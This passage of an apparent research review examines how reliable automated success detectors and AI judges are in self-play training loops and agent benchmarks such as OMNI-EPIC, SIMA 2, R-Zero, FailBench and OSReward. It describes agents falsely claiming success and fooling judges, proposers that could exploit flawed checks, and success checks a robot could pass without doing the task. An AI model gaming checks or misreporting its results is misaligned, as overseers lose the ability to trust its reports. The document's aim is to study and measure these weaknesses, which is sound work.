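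The fall understates how much harder the tasks became, because the robot started each new task with a policy it had learned on an earlier one. Faldor and colleagues therefore also trained a policy from scratch on each of the same tasks, with the same budget of 2 million steps. These policies all started with the same ability, so their results give a fixed measure of difficulty. Training from scratch succeeded on a median of 36.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 63.2 percent for the robot that built on earlier policies, and the gap widened during the runs.

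These figures all come from the success checks, so a detector that wrongly rejected more and more attempts could produce the same decline, but it could not easily produce the widening gap between the two learners. If the checks treat both learners' attempts alike, the gap between their observed success rates is the gap between their true rates multiplied by T − F. A detector that deteriorated in this way would reduce T − F and so narrow the observed gap. The simplest explanation is that the tasks became harder.

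The proposer's instructions strongly affect how many tasks the robot learns. When Faldor and colleagues removed every mention of learnability and asked only for interesting tasks, the robot learned none of them. When they kept learnability but hid the failed tasks from the proposer, the robot learned 7, and the proposer kept proposing tasks much like those the robot had already failed. These comparisons appear to rest on one run each, but they suggest that asking for novelty produces tasks too hard for the solver unless something limits their difficulty.

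OMNI-EPIC sometimes makes a task easier by relaxing its rules. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the proposer wrote an easier version, which Faldor and colleagues describe as having fewer obstacles. The printed code reduces the number only from ten to nine. The larger changes are that the obstacles now stand in a regular grid and hitting one no longer ends the attempt.

### A long run without a detector

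Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations without training the robot. To save computing time, they assumed that it could complete every task. The run shows that the proposer can generate tasks very different from the seed tasks. Many of the later tasks have moving platforms, buttons or levers, whereas no seed task contains a moving object. The run provides no evidence about detection, because a tick beside a task in the published diagram means only that success was assumed.

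In effect, the run had a detector that accepts everything. According to the proposer's printed instructions, the robot cannot pick up or carry objects, and the proposer should not suggest tasks that require it. Yet in one of the 200 tasks, the construction-site clean-up, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris and put them in bins. The archive listed every earlier task as learned, so it contained no failures that might have steered the proposer away from such tasks.

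The paper's main measure of progress also depends on the detector. It counts tasks that are new, interesting and solved. "Solved" means the success check returned true, so each false acceptance counts as progress. The measure rose throughout the shorter runs with training.

### What 72.7 percent agreement can mean

To test the success checks, Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people online. The participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and decided whether the robot had completed each task. They agreed with the success checks 72.7 percent of the time. Faldor and colleagues published only this overall figure, without separating false acceptances from false rejections or early tasks from late ones.

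Without a breakdown of the disagreements into false acceptances and false rejections, the agreement rate doesn't show how many recorded successes were real. Suppose the study had covered the run's 22 attempted tasks, with one verdict on each. Agreement of 72.7 percent would then mean 16 agreements and 6 disagreements. If all six disagreements were false acceptances, 6 of the 16 recorded successes, or 37.5 percent, would be false. If all six were false rejections, every recorded success would be real, the robot would have completed all 22 tasks, and a detector that accepted everything would have agreed with people every time.

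The participants may also have been wrong sometimes. They earned 25 cents for each response and spent less than a minute on it, and some tasks depend on details that are hard to see in a video. Without a figure for how often participants agreed with each other, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from errors in the checks.

Faldor and colleagues also considered using a vision-language model as the judge instead. In preliminary tests, they gave the model one snapshot per second, the task description and the environment code. They instructed it both to make an educated guess when unsure and to answer that the robot had failed when unsure. They concluded that such models were not yet accurate enough, but expected later ones to do better. They published no error rates, so nobody can compare the models with the 72.7 percent for generated code.

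### Success checks that accept too much

The printed code shows how a success check could pass an attempt that a viewer would judge a failure. In one task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from there to the top of the wall. The check returns true if the robot touches the wall anywhere. The wall is ten metres wide and the box only one, so the robot could pass by driving around the box and bumping into the wall.

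The reward for this task has the same flaw, because it gives ten points whenever the robot newly touches the wall. The robot learns only from the reward, but it can still learn to pass the check without completing the task if the model that writes both makes the same mistake in each. Training on this reward would push the robot toward the behaviour that the check wrongly accepts.

In another task, the robot must start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes. The one-line check returns true if any domino is moving downward at more than 0.1 metres per second when the check runs. It can therefore falsely accept a single toppling domino that never hits the next one. It can also falsely reject a successful run if all ten dominoes have already fallen and come to rest.

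In a third case, the fault is in the simulated world. The robot is supposed to cross water by jumping between five moving platforms, and the attempt is supposed to end if it falls in. But the code makes the water a solid block and ends the attempt only if the robot's body drops below the surface, so a robot that fell off a platform could land on the water, roll across it and jump onto the far platform. The check would then correctly report that the robot had reached the end, although it had not learned to cross by the platforms.

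These examples come from reading the code and are not evidence that the robot exploited any of the flaws. They show that the errors need not be random. A check that accepts any contact with the wall will accept it on every attempt, so averaging over repeated attempts will not remove the error.

### SIMA 2 and a judge that watches video

In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used a vision-language model to judge whether an agent had completed its tasks, which Faldor and colleagues had thought premature. SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so a generated program usually can't check whether the agent has, for example, gathered berries. Google's Gemini model both sets the tasks and judges the agent's attempts.

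As the proposer, Gemini suggests a task that the agent can probably do from the current state of the game. It can also use the agent's scores on earlier evaluations to steer practice toward weak skills. As the judge, it scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

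The SIMA Team chose the wording of the scoring rubric by comparing its scores on a small set of recorded attempts with human preferences. For each pair of attempts, people had chosen the one that better accomplished the task. This tests whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but it doesn't establish that 50 is the right cut-off. If people prefer one failed attempt to another because it came closer, a judge that scores them 70 and 60 matches that preference but still counts both failures as successes. The score also takes unnecessary actions into account, so a clumsy success could fall below 50.

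The first self-improvement experiment used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game. But the same judge produced these scores and supplied the training signal, so the scores would also have risen if the agent had learned to produce videos that the judge overrated.

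The next experiment, which added the task proposer, gives better evidence. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini invented, a person instructed it step by step through the game's sequence of technologies. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It could not have done this by fooling a judge, so the judge's scores must have been accurate enough for the agent to learn real skills from them. The scores could still have been wrong often, because the result does not show their error rate.

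The SIMA Team also trained the agent in photorealistic worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments. Practice in urban scenes raised scores on nearly all of the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. Scores also rose on most test tasks in natural scenes, where the agent had not practised. This makes it less likely that the agent just memorised particular scenes. However, the same judge gave the scores, so the agent might have learned behaviour that the judge overrates in both urban and natural scenes.

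The SIMA Team judged success much more carefully in its main evaluations. Five people rated each video independently, because raters do not always agree. Some programs judged success by reading text on the screen, and the team changed some of these to require that the text stay visible for several seconds, which ruled out some accidental successes. For some tasks, it also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. People can make such corrections for a known list of tasks, but not for each new task in an endless stream. The paper's main text does not compare the judge with human raters on the tasks that Gemini invented.

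### Valid questions become rarer in R-Zero

Li and colleagues provide a more detailed record from mathematics, based on the questions that R-Zero generates. They ran the system on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. From each round, they randomly sampled 200 of the proposer's questions and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid.

The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 7 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the fall. When the loop continued for ten rounds, 49.0 percent of the questions in the last round were valid, so the share did not keep falling, though sampling error could almost account for the apparent recovery.

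R-Zero's filter on answer agreement lowered the share of valid questions in round five from 39.5 percent to 27.64 percent. A valid question was therefore only about 59 percent as likely as an invalid one to pass the filter.

Li and colleagues sorted 1,317 invalid questions from the first five rounds by type. About 29 percent contradicted themselves and 27.5 percent had no solution, so more than half had no correct answer that voting could identify. Another 24 percent were ambiguous and 14 percent left out necessary information. Most of the rest were malformed.

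The proposer also became repetitive. The five most common types of question made up 17 percent of a sample of the solver's training questions in the first round and 69 percent in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it measures similarity by shared wording. Li and colleagues found that it had split the most common type in round five into 22 clusters, which weakened the penalty because the penalty depends on cluster size.

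R-Zero's proposer came to generate reworded versions of a few kinds of exercise, whereas a reward for novelty and difficulty would suggest a drift towards ever stranger mathematics. Such repetition can also fill a system's training data with bad tasks if the detector fails on the repeated kinds. Li and colleagues' figures do not show whether the most repeated types were also the ones the detector judged least accurately.

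### Repairing the questions

To test whether a growing share of invalid questions harms the solver or whether their effects cancel out, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping the subject the same and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

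The two solvers improved at a similar rate early in training and then diverged. The one trained on repaired questions finished with an average score of 49.91 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the one trained on the original questions. The base model scored 46.17 before training, so training on the original questions added only 0.37 points, even though 60 percent of them were valid.

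This is good evidence that invalid questions do damage, because the two sets were otherwise so similar. The size of the effect is less certain. A much stronger model rewrote the questions and may have improved them in ways beyond making them valid. On the other hand, the harm could be greater in the real loop, where 72 percent of the filtered questions were invalid in round five, compared with only 40 percent of the original set in this test.

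### Two gates for new questions

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, adds a validity gate and a novelty gate to R-Zero's loop. Before the loop starts, the solver trains on 1,943 questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver earns one point for answering a valid question correctly or rejecting an invalid one, and loses half a point for rejecting a valid one. During the loop, the solver examines each new question nine times. A majority of rejections keeps the question out of the training set and reduces the proposer's reward. Some of the original labelled questions stay in the training mix so that the solver doesn't lose its ability to recognise invalid questions.

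The novelty gate compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. A frozen copy of the base model decides whether any of them is essentially the same exercise, regardless of wording. A single match cancels the proposer's reward for difficulty. A question passes about 43 percent of the time if its type makes up 10 percent of the batch, and about 6 percent of the time if its type makes up 30 percent.

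The table gives the highest average that each version reached on the seven mathematics benchmarks within five rounds.

| Version | Best average |
|---|---|
| Base model, no self-play | 46.17 |
| R-Zero (neither gate) | 49.10 |
| Novelty gate only | 50.27 |
| Validity gate only | 51.02 |
| Both gates (R-Quest) | 51.64 |
| Both gates, validity judge frozen | 49.93 |

Each gate helps a little, and the validity gate helps more. In the last row, a frozen judge did the validity checks instead of the continually trained solver. This system did slightly worse in mathematics than the one with no validity gate, and slightly better on code and general reasoning. The differences are small, but they fit the concern that a detector trained on early tasks becomes less useful as the tasks change.

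The advantage of the gates is much clearer over ten rounds. R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in round three and then declined to 34.60, well below the untrained base model. R-Quest peaked at 51.92 in round ten, and in every round it scored above R-Zero's best. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds when the validity gate was removed, but it declined only mildly without the novelty gate and stayed above the base model. Li and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B-Base for this long. They ran five rounds on a second small model, OctoThinker-3B, where R-Quest's best score was 30.69 and R-Zero's was 28.25.

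With a stricter novelty gate, which made 16 comparisons per question instead of eight, the questions became more varied but the solver's scores fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter gate also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver still needed to practise.

### How reliable are the validity labels?

Li and colleagues tested R-Quest's solver after each round on the same 297 labelled questions, which they had kept out of its training. The solver's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid questions accepted and the share of invalid questions rejected, rose from 64.80 percent before the loop to 72.93 percent in round ten. In that round it rejected 86.36 percent of the invalid questions, which implies that it accepted only about 59.5 percent of the valid ones.

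The validity judge was therefore still rejecting roughly two in five good questions when it gave a single response, though the loop uses the majority verdict from nine responses. The system can lose many good questions without much harm, because the proposer writes 10,000 questions per round. But a proposer that loses reward for valid questions may learn to avoid the kinds that the solver wrongly rejects, even useful ones.

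The test is also limited because all 297 questions came from the first five rounds of R-Zero. The solver got better at judging this fixed set of old questions, but the test didn't measure how well it judged the questions that R-Quest's own proposer was writing in round ten.

GPT-5.6-Sol again judged those questions, classing 88.0 percent as valid in round one and between 94.5 and 97.5 percent from round four onward. The solver had learned to recognise invalid questions from the same model's labels. If GPT-5.6-Sol tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, the solver will not have learned to reject questions with that flaw, and the audit will count them as valid. The true share of valid questions could therefore be lower than reported.

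GPT-5.6-Sol's labelling instructions also define invalidity broadly. A question counts as invalid if it is meaningful but open-ended, or if the labeller can't judge it reliably, so a question that was merely too hard for GPT-5.6-Sol could be labelled invalid. This is probably rare, since the questions come from a far weaker model, but it would matter in a study of stronger proposers. People reviewed some of the reference answers that the automatic process had flagged as uncertain, but Li and colleagues report no rate of agreement between GPT-5.6-Sol and people on validity.

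### Wrong answers to valid questions

Li and colleagues also measured how often the majority answer was right on valid questions alone, which separates detector accuracy from validity. GPT-5.6-Sol produced the reference answers, and the questions again came from the unfiltered pool. The two systems started with similar accuracy but differed widely by round ten.

| Round ten | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
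| Questions that are valid | 49.0% | 94.5–97.5% |
| Majority answer right, among valid questions | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Questions that are valid and correctly labelled | about 1% | about 52–53% |
| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | 34.60 | 51.92 |

The third row is the product of the first two. In R-Zero, about half of the questions were still valid in round ten, so invalid questions can't account for the near-total failure of the labels, and the detector had also failed on valid questions. The 2.06 percent figure corresponds to two correct answers out of 97.

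A general decline in the solver's ability does not fully explain this either, because the solver still averaged 34.60 on the benchmarks but did far worse on its own system's questions. The proposer may have settled on questions where the solver's samples agree on a wrong answer, which the reward for partial agreement permits. The strict scoring may also have lowered the result, because it gives no credit if the majority answer is missing or GPT-5.6-Sol cannot resolve the comparison.

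R-Quest's column shows the opposite combination, with nearly all questions valid but the majority answer wrong on 45 percent of the valid ones. The gates had largely solved the problem of invalid questions but had not made the vote reliable. The solver still kept improving, perhaps because many individual rewards are right even when the majority answer is wrong.

### Other loops and a missing measurement

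*AERO* (2026) reports a similar decline in a second self-play system, which trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over five rounds. The accuracy of pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote fell steadily, to 35.06 percent in the last round. The paper's own self-correction method stayed much more accurate than voting but also declined. *AERO* attributes the fall to the proposer's move toward harder questions. That is plausible, but R-Zero's record suggests that a growing share of invalid questions could also have lowered accuracy.

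In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels questions by comparing its own repeated answers, and the labels became more accurate over three rounds even as the selected questions became harder. Unlike the previous system, this one chose its questions from a fixed pool instead of writing them, so no proposer could learn to exploit the labelling method, and the system could leave the hardest questions until the solver had improved. This suggests that the source of the questions may matter as much as their difficulty, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

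*J-Zero* (2026) describes a similar drift in task difficulty toward the limits of the solver's ability. Some of its training labels are based on the assumption that the solver's answer to a task is better than the proposer's. In every round, an outside model also judged the solver's answer better in more than 60 percent of those comparisons.

No one appears to have published a success detector's accuracy against human labels, generation by generation. OMNI-EPIC has human labels but reports the results only as one pooled figure. The SIMA Team compared its judge with human preferences while writing the rubric. Li and colleagues followed R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds, but used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol instead of humans. For robots and video games, there is evidence that tasks become harder and that some checks are faulty, but no measurement of whether the checks get worse as the tasks change.

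## Benchmarks of success detectors on harder and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can measure whether detectors get worse on harder or less familiar tasks more easily with a fixed set of labelled attempts than in a running system. Du and colleagues used such a set in 2023 to test detectors in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. They fine-tuned Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on about 547,000 attempts labelled by human raters, and compared it with a detector designed specifically for the house. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, so guessing scores 50 percent.

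| Test attempts | Flamingo | Specially designed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar agents | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New tasks, new agents | 59.3% | 49.9% |

The detectors did no worse when only the agents were new, but on new tasks one did no better than chance and the other only somewhat better. These were ordinary tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had used arcs and triangles, or hitting a candle with a pillow when no training task had mentioned hitting. Du and colleagues put human performance at about 88 percent because human raters often disagree, and the detectors came close to that level on familiar tasks.

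A new camera angle can also lower a detector's score. In tests with a real robot that inserted gears, a specially designed detector scored 98.4 percent for the medium gear from the usual camera but 53.1 percent from one behind the basket. Flamingo's score fell only from 94.4 to 89.8 percent, probably because it had been trained on far more varied images before fine-tuning.

A task can be harder in at least four ways. It can be harder for the solver to do, or harder for the detector to judge even with all the evidence. The recording may lack the evidence needed to judge it, or the task may be unlike any the detector has seen before. A task is often hard in one of these ways but not in others. For example, a peg may be easy to push into a hole, but it is hard to tell from a video whether it stopped just short of the bottom.

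### Detectors outside their training data

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. Each detector received the instruction and a recording, and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. The labels came from the original sources, for example from an operator's rating or a simulator's test of the goal. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. OMNI-EPIC's designers had rejected vision-language judges in 2024 without publishing error rates. FailBench provides such rates for robot arms.

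The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. At 0.77, the rate at which a detector accepts successful attempts is 54 percentage points higher than the rate at which it accepts failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Five of the detectors were general models that other researchers had fine-tuned to spot robot failures. All five scored below their base models, although two of the differences were tiny. Guardian, one of those two, scored 0.627 against its base model's 0.629. Fine-tuning helped Guardian on familiar recordings from two FailBench sources that its developers had built, but hurt it on the other eleven sources, where it scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639.

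A detector can have a high published accuracy and still barely distinguish successes from failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6 percent accuracy, but the model reached that score by rejecting nearly every attempt in a test where 79.7 percent of attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* trained simple word-pattern classifiers to tell customer-service agents' real successes from failures in which the agent claimed success. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 on new tasks of familiar kinds. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUC fell to about 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, it recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Labelling that many examples is little work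 for a company entering one new market, but not for a system that keeps entering new domains.

### When the recording does not settle the outcome

FailBench's hardest real data source is assembly work on a standard board, such as inserting, twisting and releasing small parts. Three cameras recorded each attempt. No detector scored above 0.60 on it, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. On another source, which contains grasping and positioning errors, Gemma scored 0.95.

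Navasardyan and colleagues attribute such differences to the visual evidence that a task leaves. Detectors do well when an object's movement shows the outcome and badly when success depends on contact. They suggest that assembly may also require knowledge of the particular board. They measured the low assembly scores, but their general explanation rests on examples they reviewed manually. They did not label every attempt by the evidence it required, so they could not directly compare attempts judged by movement with those judged by contact.

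They noticed the bias toward success in the same informal way, mainly by reading Gemma's reasoning. In one case, a gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes seemed to be between its jaws from one camera, but two other cameras showed them on the table. Gemma still called the attempt a success. It often identified the doubtful point and then accepted the attempt anyway. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so short reasoning does not explain the errors.

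Results on one set of 30 staged kitchen failures partly support this, but the bias varies between models. Gemini accepted 18 of the failures and Gemma 8, while RoboFAC-7B accepted none. Gemini accepted only 13 when it was run again for a later experiment, so a single run on 30 attempts gives only a rough estimate.

Enlarging the decisive part of an image should help a success detector when that part is small. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a box around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. For the fixed cameras, the judge then saw only that region. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, which the paper reports as a gain of 2.3 points in one place and 2.4 in another. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, 10.7 points, came on a simulated source, while four of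 the thirteen scored sources got worse or gained less than two points.

On assembly, cropping raised Gemini only from 0.567 to 0.591. Gemma did somewhat better on assembly, at 0.652, when the researchers blacked out everything outside the box instead of cropping. So part of the problem is finding the evidence in a wide shot, but most of the problem remains after cropping or masking. Neither method can help if the images do not show whether a part is seated. Force or sound recordings, which some of the sources included, might show this, but FailBench gave the detectors only images and the instruction.

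Combining judges brought little improvement. A majority vote among the three strongest scored 0.78, while the best single judge in that comparison scored 0.76. The majority vote scored 0.55 on assembly.

### Failed runs that look finished

Computer-using agents leave a fuller record than robots, because each step has a screenshot, an action and a written reason. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. People wrote the instructions, and agents from four model families tried to carry them out. Three annotators read each run in full and labelled it independently. Where they disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed the run and settled the label.

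The researchers tested 27 vision-language models as judges. Each received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7 percent, and the weakest judge reached 69.4 percent.

Across all the judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. The benchmark contains 1.3 failures for every success, so judges with equal error rates on both would produce 1.3 false acceptances for every false rejection. The rest of the imbalance comes from a bias toward acceptance. The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for about two-thirds of all errors.

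Sun and colleagues also selected 284 especially hard runs, of which about 70 percent were failures. The table shows error rates calculated from their figures for some of the judges, including OS-Shepherd-35B, which they trained themselves.

| Judge | False acceptance, all runs | False rejection, all runs | False acceptance, hard runs | False rejection, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
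| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |

Judges that were biased toward acceptance were much more biased on the hard runs. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite error, rejecting successes, so a system's choice of judge affects which kind of error it gets. Accuracy alone would be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 was 69.7 percent accurate on the hard runs, about the same as a judge that rejected everything, but it accepted about 70 percent of the successes.

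Every judge's score fell by 20 points or more on the hard runs, which were chosen because they are hard to judge. They came mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed, and the researchers looked for failures that read like completed tasks and successes that took a convoluted route. Some fall was therefore inevitable, and it does not show that judges get worse as tasks get harder to do. The result does show how bad the errors can get when failures resemble successes. Even the best judge's false acceptance rate reached 30 percent, the lower cut-off in the earlier example of a learnability filter. To exploit this, a proposer would have to find whole kinds of task on which most failures look like these.

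### How much judges rely on the agent's account

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the record to find out which ones the judges used. Changing which screenshots a judge saw altered accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7 percent of the verdicts. For comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input with some randomness reversed 6 to 9 percent.

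Sun and colleagues conclude that judges believe the agent's account over what the screen shows, which would explain why a confident claim of success fools them. The experiment only partly supports this. The text includes what the agent typed and clicked, so it provides evidence about the outcome as well as the agent's account of it. Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Since accuracy fell in both cases, the text helped the judges more than it misled them on average.

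The study of customer-service agents looks more directly at false claims. A program checks whether the final database matches the required one, regardless of what the agent said. Five judges had to separate about 105 real successes from about 95 failures in which the agent claimed success. The highest AUC was 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the researcher removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.576. Three of the other four judges also did better without the message, but with about 200 runs, differences this small could be due to chance.

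Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had, so a lack of clear instructions does not explain the poor result. The model still had to work out from the record whether the agent's actions met the specification.

The AUC of 0.64 in the customer-service comparison doesn't contradict the accuracy near 90 percent on OSReward, because the two tests measure different things. The customer-service comparison used older judges and left out failures in which the agent admits defeat, which are easy to detect. It is better compared with OSReward's hard runs, where the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 69.7 percent.

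The same study reports a best judge AUC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. This AUC measures how well a judge separates failures that the agent reported as successes from failures that it reported honestly. A perfect success detector would reject both and score 0.5, so the low AUC doesn't show that the judges mistook failures for successes.

### A judge trained on other judges' verdicts

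Sun and colleagues trained two open judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, to correct the tendency to accept runs at low cost. Human labels would have been too expensive, since people had already spent about 800 hours on the benchmark's 1,019 runs. Instead, the researchers had several strong models judge a large collection of runs and kept only those on which nearly all the models agreed and the strongest did not dissent. This left almost 100,000 training examples, each with a judge's reasoning.

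The larger model is nearly unbiased on ordinary runs but still accepts about 40 percent of failures as successes on the hard runs. Both models cost 30 to 60 times less to use than the frontier judges. Sun and colleagues report that the correction also works on other benchmarks.

The choice of training examples may partly explain this. Dropping the runs on which strong judges disagree makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the confusing cases that the new judge most needs to learn. Filtering by agreement also leaves in mistakes that all the judges share. In the benchmark, the judges tended to fail on the same hard runs, and a vote among the best three gained only about a point over the best single judge.

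### Ambiguous versions of the same request

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, varied difficulty more systematically. They generated 3,808 office-style requests, each with a list of software tools and a correct sequence of calls to them. They then rewrote every request at three levels of increasing ambiguity, keeping the correct sequence the same. Five solver models (the paper calls them generators) planned the calls. A program compared each plan with the correct sequence and scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and the coverage of the request.

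Six language models scored the same plans on the same four criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Agreement is 100 percent if a model's scores match the program's exactly, and it falls as the average distance between them grows. Each model scored the plans twice, once with the correct sequence provided and once without it.

Agreement fell from easy to medium to hard requests for all 30 pairs of generator and judge, both with and without the correct sequence. For example, when QwQ-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, agreement fell from 96.6 to 93.6 to 87.5 percent with the correct sequence, and from 95.6 to 92.1 to 84.4 percent without it. The average fall was about one and a half times as large without the correct sequence. On hard requests without the correct sequence, the six judges scored within 4.3 points of one another for every generator, so using a larger judge helped little.

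Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the judges may not have become worse at telling good plans from bad ones. The generators also made more mistakes on the hard requests, and judges working without the correct sequence had instructions to award full marks by default. If plans deserve an average score of 0.95 on easy requests and 0.80 on hard ones, the agreement of a judge that gives every plan full marks falls from 95 to 80 percent, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

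Verma and colleagues recognise both problems. They changed the default to half marks and judged the hard requests again. Agreement rose by at most 1.0 point for the three strongest generators, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. They conclude that task difficulty is the main cause for capable generators. The test rules out the default mark as the main cause for those generators, but it doesn't rule out the larger number of mistakes. Separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection at each level would show whether the judge or the set of plans was worse.

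The difficulty levels are also not all clearly distinct. In a validation test, judgments were unanimous that the hard version was harder than the medium one for 93.9 percent of requests, but that the medium version was harder than the easy one for only 58.1 percent. Verma and colleagues therefore base their argument on the difference between medium and hard.

Vague requests are also hard to score, because they may have several reasonable plans while the program accepts only one. People checked 120 hard requests, with one annotator per request, and agreed with the program on 92.7 percent of the scores, which suggests that the stored sequences are mostly fair. Agreement was lowest for arguments, at 82.5 percent, because people accepted harmless extras that the program penalised.

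Showing judges the correct reference answer sometimes lowered their average agreement, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues argue that these judges held too rigidly to the reference and penalised equivalent plans. In a control experiment on one generator's plans, they gave Gemini a reference from a different request, and its agreement on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right one. This result fits poorly with their explanation, because rigid comparison with the wrong reference should lower agreement much more. Gemini may have become stricter simply because a reference was present.

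### Judges that can solve the problem and still misjudge it

In the model described earlier, Chen and colleagues assume that a judge's verdict is as good as its ability to solve the task. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested that link in *S2J*. They asked models to answer questions with known answers, then showed them one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked which was better. In the main comparison, each model chose the wrong answer on between 14.9 and 35.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly.

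In one example, a model had to use a point on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 to find a point on y = f(x), then add that point's coordinates. It found the correct answer, 10, when solving the problem itself. As a judge, it did not use this knowledge, and it praised a faulty derivation that ended in 4 and called the correct derivation wrong.

Stronger solvers were still better judges on average. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to about 95 percent for all the models. So a model's ability to solve a task limits how well it can judge answers, as Chen and colleagues assume, but a model can judge much less accurately than that limit allows.

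In a more detailed comparison of eight small models, the gap was largest for every model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it ranged from 32.5 to 49.7 percent. Harder questions may widen the gap, but lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. A model that knows the answers to 20 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets 40 percent right, half of them by luck. If it also guesses when it judges the lucky half, it will misjudge 25 percent of the questions it answered correctly, even though it used everything it knew.

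Luck is a poor explanation for the mathematics results, since guesses rarely succeed there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, still misjudged 33.7 percent of the mathematics problems it had solved. Training it to solve each problem before judging, with rewards for both the solution and the verdict, reduced this share to 12.1 percent. Averaged over the three subjects, the combined rewards reduced it from 37.3 to 21.1 percent, while rewards for the verdict alone reduced it to 30.4 percent. *S2J* therefore suggests that training can reduce this weakness, at least where reliable answers exist to train on.

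### What each benchmark varies

None of these benchmarks makes tasks harder for the solver while holding everything else constant.

| Evidence | What varies | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, simulated house | Familiarity of agents and tasks | New tasks may be harder to judge |
| FailBench | Source of the recordings | Robot, task, camera and visible evidence all differ |
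| OSReward, hard runs | Difficulty for the judge, by selection | Share of failures |
| AgentJudgeBench | Ambiguity of the request | Number of solver mistakes |
| Customer-service study | Whether a failed agent claims success | Comparison omits honest failures |
| S2J | Subject, on problems the judge solved | Share of lucky guesses |

The evidence that unfamiliar tasks make detectors less accurate is the most direct, because Du and colleagues changed the tasks while keeping the type of agent roughly constant, and Guardian lost its advantage over the same base model when tested on data from outside its own sources. Both results concern trained detectors. A general-purpose judge has no obvious set of familiar tasks, and its errors seem to depend more on what the record shows and how closely a failure resembles a success.

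Some failures could even be easier to spot on tasks that are harder for the solver. Among failed AppWorld runs in which the agent reported an outcome, the agent claimed success in 88.2 percent at the easiest of three difficulty levels, 76.0 percent at the middle level and 70.1 percent at the hardest. A judge that relies on the agent's claim would therefore catch a larger share of the failures on harder tasks, though it might still accept more failures in total, since harder tasks usually produce more of them. The solver's ability also matters, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect. A reanalysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of labelled web-agent runs, tries to isolate it.

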